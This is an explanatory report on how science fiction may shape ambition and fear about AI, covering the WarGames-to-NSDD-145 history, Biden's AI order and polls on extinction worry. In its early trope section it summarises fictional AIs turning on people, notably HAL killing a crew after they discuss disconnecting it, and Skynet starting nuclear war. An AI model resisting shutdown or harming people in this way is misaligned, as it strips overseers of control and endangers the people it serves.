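# How science fiction shapes motivation and fear about advanced AI, and whether stories matter as much as analysis

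## Science fiction, narrative and the claim that stories move people

Science fiction is a genre of invented stories set in worlds changed by imagined science or technology. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on the genre's robots and AI, follows the literary scholar Sherryl Vint in adding that the genre is also about how science and technology affect human experience, values and ways of living. Thinking machines are among its oldest subjects, and people now make two claims about the genre's effect on the real field of artificial intelligence. The first is that science fiction makes some people want to build AI. Elon Musk, for instance, credits the novelists Douglas Adams and Isaac Asimov with shaping his philosophy. The second is that it makes everyone else afraid of AI.

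These claims often come with a stronger one, that stories drive action more than arguments do. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher who writes novels about AI, argues for it in *The unreasonable effectiveness of fiction*. Harms holds that fiction can often change minds more powerfully than non-fiction, but concedes that much of the evidence is self-reported. If Harms is right, anyone who wants to slow AI down or speed it up should probably spend less on policy papers and more on screenwriters.

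### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent advanced AI from causing severe harm, and the term also refers to the people who work on it. Acceleration is the view that AI should arrive faster and with few restraints because delay does more harm than good. *Culture in the Code* (2026), a paper on the anthropology of AI, suggests that the disagreement between the safety and acceleration camps may stem from stories both inherited. It describes both camps as believing that AGI is inevitable but disagreeing about whether it ends in extinction or flourishing.

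A narrative is an account of particular agents and linked events over time, whether invented or true, so a biography counts as much as a novel. Analysis is reasoning from stated premises and evidence to a conclusion, without a plot. To explore the worry that a company might lose control of an AI system that runs its computers, an analyst would list the system's permissions, estimate how often it errs and work out the odds of a serious failure. A novelist would follow a night-shift engineer who notices that some logs are missing. A third writer might say that the company hands over administrator rights in March and that by June nobody can take them back. This third approach is a scenario, which describes one possible future step by step, with dates, as a guide to thinking or as a forecast. A scenario has a plot, but its author asks readers to judge it as they would judge analysis.

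### The works people cite

A trope is a plot element or character type that recurs across many works, and the one that matters most for AI is the machine that turns on its maker. This trope predates computers. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student makes a living creature, abandons it in disgust and loses his family and closest friend to its revenge. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and destroy humankind. Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, called the fear of such uprisings the "Frankenstein complex". His own robots obey built-in laws against harming people, and the plots are about how those laws go wrong. The researcher Kanta Dihal remarks in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that the laws are a storytelling device, since there would be no story if they worked perfectly.

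The best-known examples of the trope come from film. HAL 9000, the soft-spoken computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills all but one of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it. Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984), is a military computer network that starts a nuclear war against humanity and sends a humanoid killer back in time to help it win. Rojas (2026) argues in *Forget Skynet* that HAL is the better warning, because the real danger may be a machine that fails to understand people rather than one that rebels against them.

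Fewer works portray AI as friendly. The ship's computer in *Star Trek*, first broadcast in 1966, answers spoken questions and does what the crew asks. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published from 1987 on, describe a rich, easygoing civilisation looked after by vast, benevolent machines called Minds. In the film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with a talking operating system, which eventually leaves him, without malice, when the AIs all depart together.

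Between May 2017 and May 2018, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge held four workshops on stories about AI with more than 150 scientists, literary scholars, journalists and others. The Royal Society published the results of this AI Narratives project in 2018 as *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. The report found that popular stories in the English-speaking West tended to give AI a human body and to end in either paradise or ruin, with little variety in their authors, their heroes or the kinds of AI they imagined. An analysis of film subtitles found that control and the loss of it were a recurring theme. These patterns arise partly because stories need conflict, a perfect world is dull to read about, and studios back films that resemble earlier hits. They also partly reflect local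 culture. British newspapers often illustrate AI with a picture of the Terminator, while the usual figure in Japan is Doraemon, a blue robot cat.

The project had less evidence about the stories' effects. The Royal Society says that fictional and non-fictional narratives both have real-world effects, but its case studies (nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change) deal with non-fiction, such as the mushroom cloud and the promise of electricity "too cheap to meter". They also rely on the recollections of people who took part in those debates. Some participants thought fear had done good by pushing the nuclear industry to build safety into its culture. The Royal Society also criticised AI stories for dwelling on technology decades if not centuries away, a criticism that has dated quickly. An ordinary conversation with a computer was plainly science fiction when Harms began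 writing about AI.

### How a story could change what people do

Stories move people most directly by influencing someone's choice of career or an investor's choice of what to fund. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, describes interviews with twenty AI researchers in the UK, which she and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard published as a pilot study, *What AI researchers read*. One of the twenty traced a career in cognitive robotics largely to reading Asimov's robot stories. In AI safety, Harms lists several researchers who cite *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. One reader of Harms's essay recalls a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning skills, where half the participants said they were there because of that novel. The book is about wizards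 rather than robots, so what drew those readers in may have been the way the hero thinks or the community of fans around the book.

Engineers can also treat a story as a design target. Jack Cover named the Taser after "Tom A. Swift's Electric Rifle", from a series of boys' adventure books. A network researcher told Dillon that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had given his team no research ideas but had made them think about a cooler interface. A design target can also attract talent and money to something nobody can build. Dillon reports that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, spent six months with scientists at a national laboratory trying without success to develop Arthur C. Clarke's space elevator.

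Stories may also move people by being vivid, since a risk that people accept in the abstract may worry them only once it happens to somebody. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those with identifiable victims raised it more than those with statistics. Readers also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, which explained the difference in concern. The experiment compared stories only with other stories, so it leaves open whether a plain argument would have raised concern as much.

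People also use stories as shorthand. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them in technical subjects, and asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI. One answered only, "Like the Matrix!" Roughly a third of the students used films this way, and one who had never seen *The Terminator* still felt influenced by it. When asked for a good future, most gave only brief answers, such as better healthcare or a robot to do the dishes. Few expected the film plots to come true, so the films seem to have shaped what these students could easily picture more than what they believed. An older British study, Hughes and Kitzinger's *Science fiction fears?* (2008), supports this distinction. It drew on 20 focus groups and 45 interviews about new technologies and found that people used fiction mostly as metaphor or illustration, often with some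 irony, and seldom as a source of facts.

Shorthand can also be used to dismiss people who are worried. *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, by Drezner, quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green dividing AI safety into people with addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". The joke discredits a concern by association, without addressing the reasons for it. Vicsek and Pinter think people may dismiss real problems because they resemble film plots, although their interviews did not measure how often this happens. The media scholar Jenny Kitzinger calls a related habit among scientists the "sci-fi alibi". As Pintér explains it, scientists avoid discussing the public's fears by blaming them on films, while the same genre is accepted as healthy inspiration for scientists. On that view, the popular claims that science fiction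 inspires experts and frightens everyone else are partly a way of deciding whose reactions to take seriously.

### Four kinds of evidence

Personal testimony is the most plentiful kind of evidence that a story changed anything, and the hardest to check. The physicist Leo Szilard said that H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which features atomic bombs, made a great impression on him but that he regarded it only as fiction. He thought of it again in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford called harvesting nuclear power hopeless and Szilard wanted to prove him wrong. Even by Szilard's own account, then, Rutherford also played a large part. People also remember these histories as simpler than they were. They often cite the communications satellite as an idea that came from Clarke's fiction, but Clarke proposed it in a letter to a magazine in 1945. Dillon concludes that claims of direct influence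 are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal, or at least less clear than they first appear.

Self-presentation adds a second problem, and it can push either way. A founder who names a favourite novel is telling an audience what sort of person is speaking. On the other hand, one commenter on Harms's essay suspects that people under-report the influence of fiction, because they want to look serious. Of the 60 students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed, eight denied that science fiction had influenced them, and seven of those eight brought it up unprompted anyway. (Mentioning a film is not proof of being influenced by it, of course.)

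Larger samples don't solve this problem. Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations*, surveyed 239 people at the UK's national astronomy meeting. Of these, 93% were interested in science fiction and 69% said it had influenced their life or career. Stanway calls this strong statistical evidence that the genre influences who becomes an astronomer, but it is strong evidence only that astronomers report such an influence. *On the links between Astronomy, Astronomers, and Science Fiction* (2024) records that respondents answered by putting stickers on a poster. The sample was therefore limited to people who stopped at a poster about science fiction, where they could see their colleagues' earlier answers. The survey also had no comparison group from another profession.

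Surveys can compare people who read or watch a kind of story with people who don't, without asking anyone to explain what influenced them. But people choose their stories, so a difference between the groups may have existed beforehand. *When can writing fiction change the world*, an essay by a working novelist, cites surveys showing that people who think climate change is a hoax rarely read novels about it. Readers of those novels would therefore be more worried than non-readers even if no book had changed anyone's mind. Surveys that link science-fiction viewing to fear of robots have the same weakness, and according to Pintér their results are mixed. Harms, who grew up on *Dune* and became a transhumanist (someone who wants to improve human beings through technology), acknowledges that one inborn disposition might explain both his taste in fiction and his transhumanism.

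In an experiment the researcher decides who gets the story, which removes the problem of people choosing their own. But exposure and follow-up are usually short. Reading one text in an afternoon is very different from seeing forty years of Terminator films, and an effect measured straight after reading may not last. The essay on fiction and change describes a rare study with a longer follow-up. Psychology students who were required to read *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a non-fiction book about food, shifted towards its views compared with students who had not read it, but most of the shift had gone a year later. A missing baseline can also make it impossible to tell whether a story had any effect. Pintér discusses a study in which 77.3% of 128 engineering students said, after watching science-fiction films and reading an article, that mechanisation would fundamentally transform the world by 2030,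 but what they thought beforehand is unknown.

The last kind of evidence is a law passing or a price falling soon after a story comes out. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about Chicago's meat-packing plants, appeared as a book in 1906, and Congress passed a federal food and drug law the same year. The novel probably helped, but reformers had been pressing for such a law for years, and the dates alone don't show how much longer they would have waited without it. Share prices are weaker evidence, because economic figures, company results and rumours can also move them on the morning a frightening story circulates. A story can also precede a similar event through luck or good judgement. In O. Henry's *Cabbages and Kings* (1904), an American fruit company overthrows a Central American government, several years before a banana company backed a real coup in Honduras, but the order of the dates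 doesn't show that the company got the idea from O. Henry. A memo or order from the time that named the story and recorded what someone decided because of it would be much better evidence.

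## How WarGames and Mission: Impossible reached American presidents

Harms opens his essay on the power of fiction with Ronald Reagan watching *WarGames* (1983). In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches North America's skies for missiles, and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer, an AI that simulates nuclear war, nearly starts a real war. Harms also cites Joe Biden, who watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* in 2023, the year he signed an executive order on AI. The evidence for the Reagan story is fairly good, though it doesn't support everything people claim about it. The only evidence for the Biden story is one sentence from an aide.

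### Reagan's question

Lawrence Lasker, one of the two writers of *WarGames*, had known the Reagans since childhood, when he served them food at his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker recalls seeing Nancy Reagan in a motorcade shortly before the film opened. He signalled that he would call her, and the next day he arranged a screening through her office. The Reagans watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release.

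The journalist Fred Kaplan's *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) gives the fullest account of what followed. Kaplan writes that Reagan met his national security advisers and sixteen members of Congress the following Wednesday to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and described the plot in detail while some of the lawmakers hid their smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey replied a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". According to Kaplan, the question led to fifteen months of memos and studies, which ended when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984.

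The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), begins by warning that government computers and communications are "highly susceptible to interception". It adds that foreign nations were already using technology extensively to exploit them, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. Reagan therefore ordered agencies to secure every system that handled classified information, and to protect sensitive but unclassified systems in proportion to the threat. He set up a steering group, mostly of cabinet members, and a committee under it to write the detailed policies. He also made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the "National Manager" for the security of these systems. The manager could examine government systems for weaknesses and had to approve all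 security standards and equipment. The government would also encourage and advise private companies.

The directive covers only one of the two dangers in *WarGames*, a stranger getting into a military computer. It doesn't address the other, an AI that controls the missiles and treats a war as a game. Reagan may not have been asking about hackers at all. Kaplan quotes only the words "Could something like this really happen?", and the explanation that Reagan meant break-ins is Kaplan's own. Reagan may have been thinking of accidental nuclear war. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, told MEL Magazine that it showed how a nuclear catastrophe could happen by accident, and the Wednesday meeting was about nuclear weapons. But Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a former NSA analyst who oversaw the Pentagon's communications and intelligence, and Latham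 answered it as a question about hacking. He later drafted the directive.

### Knowledge or attention

Latham could answer within a week because specialists had known the answer for years. In April 1967 Willis Ware, who ran the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, gave a paper on the risks of computer networks. He warned that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, anyone with the right skills could break in and explore it. The Pentagon was then preparing the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war, Kaplan reports that the project's chief scientist begged his superiors not to add a security requirement, saying it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to fly fifty miles with twenty passengers.

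Ware also helped with the film. Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, were worried that a military computer would have no link to public telephone lines, so Lasker rang RAND, whose public affairs office put him in touch with Ware. Ware told them that the computer at NORAD was closed to outsiders in theory, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open. The warning went from Ware to the screenwriters, from the film to Reagan, and from Reagan through Vessey to Latham, an old friend of Ware's who already knew about the problem. The Pentagon's experts learned nothing from the film, but Kaplan's account implies that it led Reagan to ask them a question they had been unable to interest his predecessors in.

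Jimmy Carter had already signed a directive on protecting telecommunications in November 1977, and towards the end of his term the NSA set up a Computer Security Center to test hardware and software for the Pentagon. NSDD-145 grew out of Carter's directive. According to a routing sheet of 7 September 1983, attached to an early draft in the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite the directive. The group first met on 29 August and worked from an NSA draft. The CIA official who wrote the sheet thought that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the policy, and called the NSA's new role controversial. The official did not mention the film or the president's question.

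That omission doesn't prove much, since whoever wrote the routing sheet had little reason to explain where the policy came from. The dates fit Kaplan's story. The group met about eleven weeks after Vessey gave his answer, and the main addition to the policy was computers, which is also the main thing the film could explain. But an agency that wanted more power would also have added computers when a six-year-old policy came up for revision, and the NSA stood to gain a great deal. In the CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, officials objected that other departments would lose the right to buy their own computers and word processors, and that the entire government would have to use standards set by the NSA's director.

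The draft's fate that winter is some evidence against the film's influence. According to a second CIA (1983) file, which runs into February 1984, the CIA's deputy director got computers removed from the directive altogether, and the NSA then wrote a new draft with "all the things we were against in the earlier version". It would have been odd for officials to remove the part Reagan cared about if he had still been pressing for action on hackers. The president's interest probably gave Latham and the NSA an opening in June 1983, and they did most of the pushing after that.

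### The film in Congress

*WarGames* played a more visible role in Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from it at hearings on computer crime, where it was described as a realistic picture of the threat. These hearings led to the first federal laws against hacking. Reagan signed the first in October 1984 as part of a large crime bill, and Congress expanded it in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Bankston says is still the main federal law against hacking.

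Congress was considering computer-crime legislation before the film came out, though. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on one bill held on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before the film's release. Then, in the summer of 1983, real hackers appeared, a group of young people from Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s after the local telephone code. *The Story of the 414s* (Orlando, 2020) recounts how they got into computers at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, and at a large cancer hospital in New York. One of them, seventeen-year-old Neal Patrick, testified to a House committee that September. BRG's *Nervous System* describes Patrick as a fan of *WarGames*, which made the film and the break-ins even easier to conflate. House members introduced six computer-crime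 bills that year, according to *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos. Because an older bill, a hit film and a real break-in at a weapons laboratory all encouraged legislation, there is no good way to work out how much the film contributed.

*WarGames* may also have led Congress to focus on the wrong people. The subcommittee that heard Patrick complained in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) that the media kept focusing on hackers and other outsiders, when the greatest threat came from staff with authorised access.

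### Biden at Camp David

The Biden story comes from an Associated Press article that Fortune (2023) carried on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. According to the article, Biden had relaxed one weekend at Camp David by watching the new *Mission: Impossible*. In the film's opening minutes, an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with Biden and said that if the president hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

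Reed was half joking, and his remark assumes that Biden was already worried before he saw the film. Others made the claim stronger as they repeated it. Two days later, another article in Fortune (2023) said that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Harms writes that Biden reportedly "grew concerned about AI after watching" the film, which reverses Reed's sequence.

Biden had heard about AI from many sources besides the film. Reed said in the same interview that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard voice cloning that needs only three seconds of someone's speech. Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each spent two meetings on AI. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist talked to him about using AI to explain the origins of the universe. When Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco in June 2023, he told them to take as long as they needed.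 Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing the White House.

Reed had already been working on AI for months. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, describes him hosting the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris and two other experts at the White House in the spring of 2023, when he was already in charge of the administration's AI strategy. The film didn't open until July. The Associated Press doesn't date the weekend at Camp David, so it is unclear how much of the order had been drafted by then, but the strategy and much of the outside advice came before that weekend. The final review, on the Thursday before the signing, was scheduled for thirty minutes and took seventy.

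The order itself shows little sign of the Entity's influence. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make leading AI developers share safety test results with the government. He told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for testing AI systems before release, and the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling and watermarking AI-generated content. Other parts dealt with privacy, civil rights and workers. The Associated Press links the labelling rules to Biden's alarm about fake images and voices. The testing rules are closer to the film's subject, but the order built on voluntary safety commitments the White House had already obtained from the companies.

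### How far to trust the witnesses

In both cases officials had their analysis ready, but *WarGames* prompted Reagan to ask for it, whereas Biden's staff had been briefing him for months before he watched *Mission: Impossible*. Biden's order would very probably have been the same without the film. Reagan's choice of film may have mattered more. Without it, the NSA would still have wanted authority over computers, and the 414s would still have made the news. The House subcommittee would still have called for stronger federal leadership, and GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, found the directive in line with the main thrust of its recommendations. A similar policy was therefore likely within a few years. But Latham would have had no question from Reagan to answer, and computers might have been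 left out of the directive when the CIA objected.

Reed's account is good evidence that Biden saw the film, but poor evidence about whether it mattered. Reed had helped produce the order and was promoting it to reporters, and a Tom Cruise anecdote makes a long list of instructions to federal agencies more appealing. Even an aide with no such motive couldn't know what Biden would have done if he hadn't seen the film. Vice President JD Vance, at least, was speaking for himself when he said he had read *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story.

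Kaplan's evidence is better because he drew on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library, but he published more than thirty years after the meeting. In a 1991 biography, the reporter Lou Cannon had described Reagan retelling the plot of WarGames, and Kaplan added the exchange with Vessey. People who were in the room can confirm that Reagan asked a question, but they are less able to explain why a working group met in August and what its members wanted.

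Those who knew Reagan also disagree about how films affected him. *The Reagan Presidency* (Cannon, 1991), an article adapted from the biography, presents him as drawing his sense of reality more from films than from briefing books. Weinberg says that Reagan watched films for entertainment, and that it is "just not true" that they changed his policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons. But Weinberg's denial doesn't cover computer security, and he concedes that *WarGames* stayed on Reagan's mind.

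### What lasted

Biden's order was in force for less than fifteen months. By October 2024 federal agencies had completed more than a hundred of the actions it required, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told officials to end Biden's measures on advanced AI. Some restraints have since returned. In June 2026 Trump issued an order on AI security and a national security memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that they aim to speed up the government's use of AI but include protections against releasing models with undetected flaws.

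NSDD-145 lasted longer, in a reduced form. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to an intelligence agency having power over civilian computers, and Congress passed a law that took that power away. MEL Magazine says the directive's committee never formed, but at least part of the new structure was working by January 1987, when it issued the NTISS *Advisory Memorandum on Office Automation Security Guideline* (1987). George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive in July 1990, and the Committee on National Security Systems' *National Directive on Security of National Security Systems* (2004) still cited it as its authority. High-level attention faded much sooner. Kaplan writes that when real intrusions revived the subject under Bill Clinton, senior officials were shocked at how exposed the country was. They had forgotten NSDD-145 or had never heard of it.

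## The Terminator and the public's fear of AI

The effect of films on the public's fear of AI is hard to trace. Nobody records which films each person has seen, and the ones that people blame are so famous that almost everyone knows something about them. Many experts take the films' influence for granted. In the interviews behind *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts said that the public probably connects AI with a robot uprising out of science fiction. If that connection is what frightens people, those who watch the most science fiction ought to be the most afraid, and the level of fear ought to have stayed fairly steady since *The Terminator* came out in 1984.

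### Recognising the Terminator

In 2019 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked people aged 16 and over which AI machines they knew from films, books or comics. According to *AI and science fiction*, a chapter of a master's thesis, 76% named the Terminator. The German Informatics Society, which commissioned the survey, announced that the country's best-known AIs were the Terminator, a killer, and R2-D2, a loyal robot from *Star Wars*.

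People can recognise the Terminator without thinking of it whenever AI comes up. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing AI brought to mind. Almost half gave a general answer about technology, most often robots or computers. Only 11% mentioned science fiction. The Terminator and Skynet were the most common examples, but just 35 people, fewer than 2% of the sample, named either of them. The paper uses the term "Pandora's box" for answers about AI getting out of control or doing harm, which 13% of people gave. Some of them mentioned the end of the world, while others mentioned surveillance or lost jobs. Only about 1% of the sample gave a Pandora's box answer that also mentioned science fiction.

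Many of the answers were only a word or two long, so the survey probably missed films people would have mentioned in a longer conversation. In the Budapest interviews, which lasted up to an hour, 50 of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. The students described bad futures vividly and good ones sketchily, a contrast Vicsek and Pinter call an "AI futures imagination gap". More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about.

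Even so, most of them thought films greatly exaggerate something real, and they tended to expect anything resembling the films to be 100 to 200 years away. Only two of the 60 considered science fiction highly realistic, and six dismissed it as entirely unrealistic. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so unfair to it. But young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than others, so an older or less educated group might have taken the films more seriously.

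### Are frequent viewers more afraid?

Brewer and colleagues also tested whether science fiction turns people against AI. They asked how much people supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI, and combined the answers into a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). They also asked how often people watched science-fiction films and shows. After accounting for politics, religion, education, income and other differences, they found no significant link between watching science fiction and support for AI. They interviewed 1,205 of the same people again in the autumn, and how much science fiction people watched didn't predict how their views had changed either.

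In 2020, frequent viewers were also no more likely to see AI as a dangerous Pandora's box. People who followed technology news were more likely to see it that way, but they were also more likely to say that AI would bring progress, and they supported it more overall.

Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the researchers' statistical model predicted support for AI of 2.89 for science-fiction fans and 2.30 for people who never watched the genre. Among fans, predicted support was lower for those who regularly talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues (1.77) than for those who never did (2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that frightening films make better conversation than reassuring ones, which is plausible. But adding these combinations to the model explained less than one extra percentage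 point of the variation in people's views, so we can't learn much about the public as a whole from either pattern.

Watching science fiction is also sometimes associated with enthusiasm for technology much stranger than AI. In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, frequent viewers were more likely to support research on uploading human minds to computers. *Black Mirror* is one of the shows that have dealt with mind uploading, and in it one uploaded person is repeatedly electrocuted. Respondents who felt more absorbed in science fiction were also keener on making other planets habitable.

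These findings don't show that the films reassured anyone. People who love gadgets are more likely to watch science fiction and more likely to welcome AI, so watching it would be correlated with welcoming AI even if films had no effect. The correlation could exist even if every film frightened its viewers a little, as long as the fans were keen enough on AI to begin with. For the same reason, films could have had a real effect in 2020 despite the lack of any overall link, because the fans' enthusiasm could have offset their fear. Interviewing the same people twice helps because it shows how each person's views changed, but gadget lovers may also have reacted differently to six months of news about AI.

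People who avoid science fiction are a poor comparison group because they can still learn its tropes secondhand. One student told Vicsek and Pinter that she never watched it and knew about robot takeovers from other people and internet jokes. If the trope reaches nearly everybody, comparing heavy and light viewers will miss most of its effect. The surveys are therefore good evidence against the simple claim that people fear AI more the more science fiction they watch, but they don't show whether the public as a whole would be calmer if nobody had made *The Terminator*.

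### Astro Boy and Japan

One way round that problem is to look at a country with different stories, usually Japan. Astro Boy, a kind-hearted robot child, has been a hero there since the 1950s, and Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat, is also very different from the Terminator. The theory is that people in Japan learned to welcome AI from stories about friendly robots, while people in the West learned to fear it from Hollywood films.

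The stories do differ to some extent. Vicsek and Pinter note that cross-national research has found Western cultural influence worldwide, with distinct local features clearest in certain Asian countries. But the theory also requires that the stories caused the attitudes. Japan has an ageing population, a shortage of workers and long experience with industrial robots, and any of these could make people more relaxed about machines. A public that already liked robots would buy more comics about friendly ones. And Japanese audiences have been watching the Terminator films for decades too.

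Changes within a single country are easier to interpret. Americans in 2026 grew up with much the same films as Americans in 2023, so if their fear of AI changed between those years, something else was probably responsible.

### Has fear of AI risen?

Few polls repeat the same question about AI over many years, according to Our World in Data. The most useful one here is by the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. The figure had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to the trade site MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% at the start of April 2026.

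The samples from the end of 2024 onwards had only about 1,100 people each, so a change of two or three points between them means little. The drop to 36% and the recovery to 45% are too large to be chance. But Americans were about as worried in spring 2026 as in spring 2023, even though AI had improved enormously in between. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* came out between the two 2023 polls, and concern was slightly lower in the second.

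In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. *The Terminator* is unlikely to explain a rise that occurred only among liberals and only after 2023.

The polls of September 2026 produced much more alarming headlines. Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults and found that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to its story as quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the 63% were roughly those who put the chance at "moderate" or higher, and that 17% of all respondents were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out. Only 22% thought the risk was very small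 or non-existent. Harris voters were more worried than Trump voters, but only by 70% to 60%.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

These figures don't show that fear rose by nearly thirty points in six months from YouGov's 45%, because the polls asked different questions. Someone can be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival without being concerned that it "will cause" the end of the human race, and Politico asked about the chance of disaster rather than about concern. Being "concerned" can also mean either thinking that extinction is likely or only thinking that it would be very bad. A stricter question gets a much lower figure. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026)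 describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters around the start of June 2026, in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely. Only 6% of the voters listed AI as one of their two most important issues, so most of those who expected extinction apparently considered other issues more important.

Fear probably rose that September, but by less than the headlines suggested. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing concern in Britain after a week of public warnings. In the United States, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, nearly the same share as in March. People may have become more afraid for humanity without changing their minds about what AI would do to them personally.

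CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development rather than stop it. In an October AP-NORC poll, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

### What changed, if the films didn't

One obvious change is that people now use AI themselves. In June 2025 about a third of Americans used AI tools at least weekly, and by April 2026 the figure was 37%. Weekly users are more hopeful than everyone else. In the June 2025 poll, 51% of them expected AI to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad, compared with 47% of the whole sample who expected it to be bad. Some of that gap is again self-selection, since people who dislike AI tend not to use it. Katherine Ognyanova, quoted in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It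 in Charge* (2026), says that use appears to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. If so, use is unlikely to be what makes people afraid. But wider use hasn't reassured the public as a whole. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that American views of AI science and scientists did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even though more people had started using AI.

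Using AI seems to change what people worry about. Vicsek and Pinter held half their interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. Students in the earlier interviews had little experience of AI beyond assistants such as Siri and relied heavily on films. Those interviewed later talked more about their own experience with chatbots, and their worries shifted towards misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Chatbots' fluent conversation made the films seem less far-fetched to some students and silly to others.

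Fear of unemployment probably wasn't driving concern about extinction, though worry about jobs is widespread. In April 2026, 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. In Britain, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found seven in ten people worried about the economic effects. But the share of American workers who feared for their own job, hours or pay was 35% in July 2023 and 36% in April 2026, and YouGov found almost the same figure in between. Over roughly the same period, concern about extinction fell by ten points and then recovered.

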